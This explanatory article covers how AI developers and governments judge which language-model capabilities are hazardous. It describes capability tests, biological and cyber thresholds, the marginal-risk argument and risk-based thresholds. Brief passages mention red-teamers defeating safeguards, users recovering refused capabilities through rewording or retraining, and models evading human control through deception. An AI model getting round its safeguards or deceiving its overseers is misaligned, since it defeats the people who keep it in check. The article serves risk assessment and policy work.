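# Deciding which capabilities of large language models count as hazardous: thresholds, decision-makers and limits on publication

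## Dual-use models and the tests for dangerous capabilities

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text. It can answer questions, write software and, when its developer connects it to other tools, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of these models' capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. Developers and governments therefore test new models for hazardous capabilities, which are those that would materially raise the chance or scale of severe harm without safeguards. Depending on the results, a developer may add safeguards, restrict who can use the model, or withhold it.

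The usual example of a dual-use capability comes from biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, observed in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that research skills that advance drug discovery could also lower the barriers to developing biological weapons. A model that can work out why an experiment with a virus failed is useful both to a vaccine laboratory and to someone trying to grow the virus as a weapon. In cyber security the overlap is even closer. A model that finds a flaw in a program helps the program's maintainers repair it, but an intruder could use the same finding to break in before they do. A developer who blocked every request to look for flaws would also stop defenders from using the model to find them.

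NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, has noted that not all foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which companies build products) display dual-use capabilities. Because size alone does not make a model dangerous, someone has to test models to find out which ones have these capabilities.

### Capability, propensity and risk

People debating dangerous models often confuse capability, propensity and risk. Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. Propensity is what the model tends to do in ordinary use, such as refusing to help with an attack or breaking into a system that nobody asked it to touch. Risk is the likelihood and severity of the harm that may follow. It depends on many things besides the model, including who has access, what materials and skills they still lack, and how quickly defenders respond.

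A model trained to refuse dangerous requests keeps its capability, and a user can recover it by finding wording that gets around the refusal or by retraining a downloaded copy. A model may also explain a dangerous procedure correctly but add almost no risk, because people can already find the same explanation with a search engine. The Frontier Model Forum calls the risk that a model adds "marginal risk". It lists heightened marginal risk among the features of dangers that belong in a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on thresholds, evaluations and the resulting safeguards.

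*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes getting from capability to risk as mapping the causal paths from hazard to harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each one is. It finds no consensus on the best way to do this for AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI reflects this difficulty. Developers who sign the code must define their risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add propensities and risk estimates, according to the passage quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. Capability comes first in practice because testers can measure it before release.

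### Four kinds of test

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, a task that could contribute to severe harm. The easiest kind to run is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the model reads a laboratory problem with a list of statements and has to pick out all the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading reasoning model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists within their own specialties. Testers can repeat a benchmark on every new model, which makes it good for tracking progress, but it only tests single answers to well-defined questions. Scoring rules can also fail to separate capability from propensity. On one longer virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues scored a refusal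 as zero, so a model that knew the answer but declined to give it would have received the same score as a model that did not know.

In expert red-teaming, a specialist questions the model instead of using a fixed set of questions. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as organized testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. When the concern is weapons or intrusion, the red-teamer is typically a biologist, chemist or security specialist who questions the model at length, follows up on its answers and judges whether the advice would have helped a real project. The same person may also try to defeat the safeguards, which is a different test from finding out what the model knows. Red-teaming can find problems that no benchmark author thought to ask about. However, the verdict depends on judgment,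 so another expert may disagree, and a failed attempt may mean only that the team did not find the right approach.

Uplift trials measure how much better people perform a task with a model than with a stated baseline of other tools, usually the internet. The largest public trial of laboratory work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of the time, with the models' safety classifiers off. For eight weeks the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models and 5 of the 76 without completed the core tasks. The group with models did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding against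 55 percent, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, but their range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes the possibility of no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A trial of computer-based tasks had a very different result. Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave novices biology problems to solve, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores for comparison. Yet the models often did better alone than novices did using them, so an uplift figure depends on how well people use a model as well as on the model itself. Since both trials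 used models of about the same generation, the difference in results probably comes from the tasks, because it is easier to convey advice than manual technique through a chat window. So few participants finished the laboratory tasks that the laboratory trial could also have missed a moderate effect. Neither trial is evidence that the much stronger models developers have released since are safe.

To test a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, testers build cyber ranges, which the *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes as controlled, interactive environments that imitate an organization's network. The tester gives the model a starting point and a goal, such as control of a particular machine, and records how far it gets. The model has to chain many steps together and recover from its mistakes, so the exercise is closer to a real intrusion than any set of questions.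 However, fixed ranges are becoming too easy for strong models. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker took full control in every professional- and military-grade exercise the researchers tried, on networks of 20 or more machines. Attackers' success rates across the fixed scenarios ranged from 41 to 100 percent, but fell to between 0 and 55 percent with an AI defender in the network. An undefended range can therefore overstate what a model would achieve against a company watching for attacks. Once strong models pass every scenario, the range also no longer shows how much stronger the next model is.

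Developers run many of these tests on their own models, typically during training, before release and afterwards. They also rely on contractors and independent groups. SecureBio and Scale AI run biology evaluations, the research organization RAND has assessed biological risk, and Active Site, a group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, led the 153-person laboratory trial. The UK government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models and built Inspect, the software Zhang and colleagues used to run their benchmark questions. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. Both have tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

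### From experiments of concern to frontier models

Biologists faced a version of this problem two decades earlier. In 2004 a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink produced the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually known as the Fink report. The committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern", including work that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen more transmissible or help it escape detection. It wanted informed scientists to review such experiments before anyone carried them out, or at least before anyone published them in full detail.

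The committee preferred to have scientists and journals govern publication themselves rather than have the government control it. It accepted formal classification where secrecy was necessary but declined to endorse a looser category of "sensitive but unclassified" research. It argued that vague categories would scare scientists away from defensive work, which it judged a greater danger than an occasional harmful publication. A dispute over bird-flu papers later challenged that preference for self-governance.

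US policies of 2012 and 2014 turned the idea into rules for federally funded laboratories. They covered "dual use research of concern", meaning life sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly misapplied to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Because such a broad definition is hard to apply, the government added a list. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), the rules for institutions covered only research that directly involved one of 15 agents and toxins and fell into one of seven categories of experiment. The office had asked whether to include experiments done purely on computers. Two comments supported including them, but the government kept the narrower scope.

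A scientist can quickly check a list to see whether a rule applies, but the rule then misses anything left off the list. A broader policy followed in 2024, but it was harder to interpret. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, who complained of undefined terms and warned that two institutions could read the same rule differently. One participant said that those responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". President Trump rescinded the policy in 2025.

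Its replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is stricter. It bars federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. Several of the outcomes closely follow the Fink committee's classes. The American Society for Microbiology objected that such broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. The prohibition does not cover purely computational research, including the development of models, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.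 For the computational research it leaves exempt, the policy provides for a group of officials to monitor developments where biology and AI overlap.

In October 2023 a White House order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and useful across many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyber attacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model that met these conditions was covered even if its developer had added safeguards against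 misuse. The test therefore concerned a model's capabilities, not its propensities or any harm it had caused, although the order also used computing power to decide which developers had to report to the government.

The shift from experiments to models mattered because a committee can read what a scientist intends to do and weigh the benefit of that one project, while a general-purpose model isn't tied to any project and the same copy serves millions of people with different aims. The definition did not last long as policy. President Trump's administration revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

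Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, had meanwhile made voluntary commitments about the most advanced models by signing the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no mitigation could keep a model's risks below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The companies could define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They also promised public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to its benefit to society, and agreed to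 share more with trusted bodies such as governments.

At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, as the UK Government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine of these frameworks contained capability thresholds. These are levels of model ability, fixed in advance, that trigger safeguards, restrictions or review. The wording of the thresholds differs from company to company.

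The Seoul signatories agreed that there should be a line between useful and hazardous capabilities and left each company to decide where to put it. That raises three questions: where the line lies, who draws it and decides that a model has crossed it, and what evaluators may say in public about results that could help an attacker.

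## What makes a capability hazardous

To apply the definition of a hazardous capability to a model, developers have to settle whom the model helps, what it helps those people make, what they could have made without it, and how much harm would follow. Two companies could get identical test scores from the same model and still disagree about whether it is hazardous because they settled these points differently.

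### The parts of the definition

Companies agree most closely on which potential users worry them. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) compared the biological thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that all six were slight variations on one threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat significantly more than the other resources they could use. Few people have the training to make a biological weapon, so a model that could replace that training would greatly increase the number of people who might succeed.

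A claim that a model "helps novices" can refer to people with quite different levels of expertise, including some with technical training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. Microsoft's framework, as it stood in May 2025, described someone with that kind of education as "medium-skilled" and had a separate, more serious level for models that help people with less skill.

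Thresholds also distinguish known threats from novel ones. A known threat is an existing pathogen or chemical agent, and the main obstacle to making it is usually practical skill. A novel threat is a newly designed or altered agent, so existing vaccines, treatments and detection methods may fail against it. Very few people could make one, even with a good laboratory. Companies therefore tend to base thresholds for known threats on how much a model helps novices, and thresholds for novel threats on how much it helps experts. Microsoft also assigned a Medium rating to any model that offers a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat.

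The definition is vaguest about how much help is enough. Companies write "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean. None of the six companies' thresholds contains a number that would settle whether, for example, the fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured among novices is significant. Amazon and Meta add that the person must be able to do the work "reliably" or "consistently", so a single lucky success doesn't count. The Forum also warns that information alone may not be enough, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It recommends using the threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards.

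OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic sets a much higher threshold for novel weapons, which must have the potential for consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A novel weapon that could kill ten thousand people would meet OpenAI's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's threshold.

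### OpenAI's five criteria

Companies also have to choose which capabilities to test for in the first place. OpenAI tracks a capability, meaning that it measures it for each covered release and prepares safeguards in advance, if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
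3. Severe: the harm would reach the level of deaths, injuries or economic damage given above.
4. Net new: people could not bring about the same outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to stop it from following.

In April 2025 three areas met these criteria: biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI systems' ability to speed up AI research.

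An outcome counts as "net new" if existing tools could not produce it at the same scale, for the same cost or in the hands of the same people. Governments have built biological weapons before, but one built by a group of novices would still be new. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as its example of existing resources. It leaves frontier AI out of the comparison, so an outcome is still new even if a rival's model already makes it possible.

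The five criteria are narrower than the definition of a hazardous capability. OpenAI does not track nuclear and radiological capabilities, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. It places these capabilities in a research category for areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all the criteria. A dangerous capability can therefore be missing from the tracked list because it is hard to measure.

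OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework on the grounds that its risks do not fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the argument "entirely unpersuasive to me". He pointed to the framework's first version, whose Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. It is easy to imagine such a model causing a catastrophe, but much harder to imagine a chatbot that shifts a few opinions doing so. Whether persuasion meets the criteria therefore depends on which model a developer considers, and the criteria do not specify how far into the future developers should look.

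### Biological and chemical thresholds side by side

Anthropic's wording below comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as the newest on a page updated on December 2. OpenAI's wording comes from version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI was still applying version 2's thresholds that September. Google DeepMind's wording is what the Frontier Model Forum recorded in May 2025.

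| Threshold | Whom the model helps | Threat | Baseline in the wording | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools "available in 2021" | Terror attacks that cause severe harm |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works "without human intervention" | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector"; for a model working alone, a regulated or novel biological threat | None | Possibly millions of deaths |
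| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon | None | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Novel chemical or biological weapons | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level | A "low-resourced actor" | Any that "dual-use scientific protocols" could serve | None | A "mass casualty event" |

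OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's non-novel threshold look almost the same, but OpenAI's covers help with creating a threat, while Anthropic's covers help with creating or obtaining a weapon and also deploying it. A model that could guide a novice through production but could not help with delivery would meet OpenAI's threshold and might not meet Anthropic's. OpenAI's is more cautious here, since someone who has made a dangerous pathogen has already overcome one of the main obstacles.

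The thresholds for novel weapons differ more. OpenAI's Critical level depends on whether the model can "enable" an expert to develop the threat, while Anthropic's threshold depends on whether the model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading programs. The model crosses the threshold if that team could use it to design, validate, formulate and spread a weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Outstanding help with the design would not be enough if the team still needed a specialist for the rest. Anthropic's version is more precise about the people involved, but it is harder to test because no one can safely run the whole project as an experiment.

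One part of OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that, when connected to laboratory equipment, can complete the whole cycle of engineering or synthesis by itself. Uplift trials are the most direct evidence about novices, but they compare people's performance with and without a model, so they cannot show whether a model meets this criterion.

Google DeepMind instead describes the person's resources and doesn't mention their training. A skilled biologist with little money could count as a low-resourced actor, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would call that person a novice.

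### Choosing a baseline

Any measure of uplift needs a baseline of how well people would have done without the model. The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the model does.

Whether a model counts as hazardous can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a small group of novices would have a 1 percent chance of making a certain pathogen with the tools of 2021, 2 percent with today's search engines and public databases, 5 percent with a rival company's released model, and 6 percent with a new model. The new model adds five percentage points compared with 2021, four compared with searching today, and one compared with the rival's model. A company with a threshold of three points would call the new model hazardous on the first two baselines but not on the third.

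The choice of baseline determines what a comparison measures. The 2021 baseline predates the public release of ChatGPT, so comparing a model with it shows roughly how much recent AI models have added in total. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons already includes the early chatbots, so a comparison with it leaves out their contribution. Comparing a model with today's search engines shows what someone gains by asking it instead of looking things up, and comparing it with rival models shows what its release alone changes.

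A developer who uses the internet of 2021 as the baseline also has to estimate part of the comparison, because nobody can give volunteers the internet as it was then. If public resources have improved since 2021, a trial whose control group uses today's internet will tend to understate the uplift over that baseline. Today's internet is also becoming a poor substitute for a world without AI, because search engines now show AI-written answers. Researchers who want to measure what AI adds have to decide whether the control group may read those answers, and the decision can change the result.

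The Frontier Model Forum calls the right baseline an open question. It argues that fixing a year prevents a "shifting goalpost", in which each new model seems to add little because general resources have also improved, even as models become more dangerous in absolute terms. But it also thinks a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long run. Almost any capable model would now explain laboratory work better than the tools of 2021. As models improve, a threshold based on that year will tend to flag all of them, so it will stop helping developers distinguish between releases.

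### The marginal-risk argument

Some developers and commentators argue that a capability adds no hazard if people can already get it elsewhere. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A capability is hazardous only if releasing the model raises the chance or scale of severe harm.
2. Whether the release raises it depends on what the people concerned could do without the model.
3. Those people can already use something else that is equally capable and no better guarded.
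4. The release therefore gives them nothing new, and the capability adds no hazard.

The argument is hard to dismiss because anyone who measures uplift already accepts that it matters what people could do without the model. Blocking a dangerous answer that is freely available from another model may also do little to stop an attacker, while still inconveniencing the vaccine researcher who asks for it.

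Most of the difficulty lies in the claim that people already have an equivalent. A rival model may score the same on a benchmark but cost more, run only on expensive hardware or give less reliable advice over a long project. Its safeguards may be stronger than they appear, and its owner could later improve them or withdraw the model, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Even a true equivalent can make two models more useful to an attacker than one, because the attacker can use the second to check the first one's answers or to get answers when the first one refuses.

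The argument can also become circular. Suppose two companies each release a dangerous model, and each argues that its own adds no danger because the other's is available. Each is right, since removing one model would leave the other in place. But the two models together have created a danger that did not exist before, and effective safeguards on both would remove it.

A moving baseline has a similar flaw over time, because it captures only the latest increase and not the total. Suppose a company flags any model that raises novices' chance of success by more than five percentage points over the best model already available, and each new release adds three points. Starting from 1 percent, the chance reaches 4 percent after one release, 7 after two and 19 after six, but the company never flags a release. If it had measured from the original 1 percent, it would have flagged the second release.

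Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies on the marginal-risk argument alone. OpenAI keeps the 2021 baseline when it classifies a model as High in biological capability, but it considers rivals' releases when it decides on safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

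Anthropic has moved further toward the marginal view. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause if it could not provide adequate protections, whatever its competitors did. The current version treats safety as a collective problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic still promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small. When a marginal-risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must describe how its models and protections compare with competitors', and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

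A fixed baseline is better for classifying models, but a company can reasonably consider current conditions when choosing safeguards. Keeping the two decisions separate lets it respond to rivals while still tracking how much the danger has grown. This protects the public only if the company assesses its rivals honestly, and commercial pressure gives it a reason to underrate their safeguards.

### Gross harm, net harm and three test cases

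Marginal risk leaves out harm that would have happened without the model. Net harm is gross harm (the harm that people could do by misusing the model) minus the harm that the model prevents, for instance by speeding up a vaccine or repairing software. A model can have large gross harm but negative net harm, meaning that the world is safer with it than without it.

The biological and chemical thresholds in the table all concern total harm, without subtracting benefits such as lives saved by new medicines. Companies consider benefits later, when they decide what to do about a model. Anthropic, for example, requires its risk reports to explain whether benefits justify the risks that remain after safeguards. Three cases show how well this arrangement works.

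A model might halve the time a trained virologist needs for a familiar experiment but give advice too terse for a beginner to follow. It would not reach OpenAI's High level, which is about novices, or the Critical level, since it produces no novel threat and does not work alone. It would cross neither of Anthropic's thresholds. Under Microsoft's 2025 wording it would probably rate as Medium. Whether it is hazardous under the general definition depends on whether lack of time was holding the expert back. The model changes the chance of harm very little if the expert would have finished anyway, but someone with only a few months of funding, or a short time before colleagues become suspicious, may now succeed where they would have failed. The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar view, saying that more efficient gene-editing work by a trained biologist may cross a critical threshold if it lets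 them create a highly dangerous new pathogen more effectively than they otherwise could.

Trained users are also a practical concern. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. This is a reason to doubt that a test designed around novices covers all the relevant users, though it does not establish that the scientists intended to make a weapon or that Claude gave them significant uplift.

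A model that helps vaccine research and weapons research equally is hazardous under every definition based on gross harm. The two kinds of help do not cancel out, because a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution before it protects anyone, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion reflects this difference, since a cure that arrives a year later does not undo a harm that spread faster than anyone could respond.

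The benefits still matter for the choice of safeguards. A developer can often partly separate the two groups of users, for instance by blocking certain requests from the public but allowing them from researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters in this way, but the filters still hinder others. Anthropic has strengthened the safeguards in its latest models to restrict biological research that people could also use to make weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI That Could Have Supported Biological Weapons* (2026). Some of the people who run into those restrictions will be doing the vaccine work that makes the model valuable.

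The case for measuring net harm is stronger when a model helps defenders more than attackers, which is most plausible in cyber security. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. If they do so often enough, attacks could become rarer as models improve. But the benefit depends on who gets the model first and how quickly organizations install the fixes. A hospital that takes months to update its software may be worse off even if the average company is safer, and an overall figure for net harm would not show this.

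In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI classified Astra at its Critical level for cyber security and did not lower the rating to account for the model's value to defenders. It considered that value when planning the release, in which a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber capabilities first and more defenders would get them later. OpenAI expected the safeguards at launch to interrupt some legitimate security work.

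Classifying capabilities by gross harm makes sense when a developer can restrict attackers without shutting out defenders, because misuse is then worth preventing however large the benefits are. It works less well for a model that anyone can download and modify, because the developer cannot give defenders more access than attackers, and users can remove the safeguards. The developer can then only release the model to everyone or withhold it, and so has to estimate net harm despite the uncertainty.

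## Four ways to set a threshold

Developers and regulators have four main ways to decide when a model needs safeguards or closer scrutiny. They can measure the computing power used to train it, test its capabilities, assess whether it could cause particular disasters, or estimate how much harm its release would do. Computing power is the easiest to measure but the weakest guide to danger. People ultimately care about expected harm, which is the hardest to estimate.

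### Computing power, capabilities, outcomes and risk

A compute threshold covers any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act sets this number at 10^25. Providers of models above it must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The US executive order of October 2023 used a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, and required developers only to notify the government and report who held the model, how they protected it and what red-teaming had found.

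A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, which a developer can work out before training starts. More computing power has tended to produce more capable models, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a compute threshold can miss small models with dangerous capabilities and give evaluators too many large, harmless ones to examine. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine.

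Capability thresholds, the most common type in companies' frameworks, are more closely tied to harm, but they don't account for how the model will be deployed. A model that can break into company networks crosses the same capability threshold whether its developer plans to sell it to everyone or give only ten banks access.

To set an outcome-based threshold, a developer lists outcomes it will not accept, describes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause them, and tests whether its own model could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum gives Meta's February 2025 framework as its example. The advantage is that general skill in chemistry or programming does not count against a model unless it would make one of the scenarios possible. But the developer may overlook a scenario, and the word "uniquely" brings back the marginal-risk argument, since a model does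 not meet that test if a rival's model can do the same.

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the chance that criminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already use such thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

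Some risk thresholds use expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. This makes different dangers easy to compare but hides how bad the worst case is. A 1 percent chance of $10 billion in damage has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $100 million, although a government might fear the first far more. Many regulators therefore set a separate limit for single events that kill many people.

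Whether a model counts as hazardous can depend on the type of threshold. Suppose a company trains a small model solely to find flaws in software. A compute threshold would probably miss it, while a capability threshold for cyber attack could catch it. An outcome-based threshold would catch it only if the flaws the model found made one of the listed attacks possible. A risk threshold might let the company give the model to fifty vetted defenders but not sell it to the public.

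### Deriving capability thresholds from risk

Koessler and colleagues at the research centre GovAI propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps the ways in which a model's capabilities could lead to harm. Next it estimates the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards, and makes that level the capability threshold. Testers then only have to measure what a new model can do.

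Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.1 percentage points a year in the chance of a certain attack. Analysts estimate that a model able to guide a novice through half the steps would add 0.02 points, and a model able to guide them through all the steps would add 0.5. The threshold then belongs somewhere between those two levels of capability.

The main reason to start from risk is that thresholds exist to limit harm to the public. A company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk cannot tell whether its cyber threshold tolerates ten times as much risk as its biological one. If it measured both in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, it could spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would make this possible even without a fixed limit. But a limit set in advance makes it harder for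 a company to decide, once it has a product to sell, that the risk was acceptable all along. A risk limit also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, because the regulator specifies only the maximum acceptable risk.

The strongest counterargument they offer is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, partly because there are few past incidents to learn from. Companies know their models and governments know more about potential attackers, so neither has all the relevant information. Jackson and colleagues trace the standard method of estimating risk to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which broke a possible accident down into smaller failures and gave each one a probability. That works when engineers can list the ways a machine may fail, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for such a list.

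A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates, or require companies to have different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, so that no assessor controls the total. Another objection is that AI developers, like electricity suppliers, cannot foresee or be held responsible for everything people do with their product. Koessler and colleagues agree but think regulators can address this by limiting the threshold to certain harms, such as single large-scale events for which no downstream company could be held responsible. Finally, someone has to decide how much weight to give a human life, future generations and the benefits of the technology. People will disagree about all of these, but companies already make such judgments implicitly whenever they release a model.

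Even an agreed limit means little until someone defines its scope. US regulators once allowed a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers, then replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but anyone who didn't know the scope of each limit would think the rule had become three times looser. For AI, a limit that covered only harm within 12 months would leave out a biological weapon that took three years to develop.

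Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions. Any error in a risk estimate carries over to the capability threshold based on it, so an estimate too unreliable to decide a release may also be too unreliable to help set a threshold. But analysts who use an estimate to set a threshold can make it early, publish it and correct it before a decision about a particular product depends on it.

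### The companies' cyber thresholds

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to do this kind of calculation. They want a common minimum that every company would have to meet, so that none could gain an advantage by adopting weaker thresholds. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. For cyber attacks, they began with the published wording of three companies.

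| Company and level | What the model must be able to do | Stated comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal | None |
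| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | None |

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described the kind of attacks that worried the company but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold cover similar dangers, but a model reaches OpenAI's as soon as it has the relevant ability and Google DeepMind's only if that ability would add severe expected harm. A model that automates attacks could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold first. Comparing the two requires estimating how much harm a capability would add.

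### Calculating the harm from cyber attacks

Anterola and colleagues divide cyber crime into ten types of attack, which they call pathways. For each one they multiply the number of attempts in a year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). They do this once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it, subtract, and add up the results. Then they multiply by a factor, s, for how widely the developer releases the model:

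Added harm = s × the sum, over all pathways, of (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

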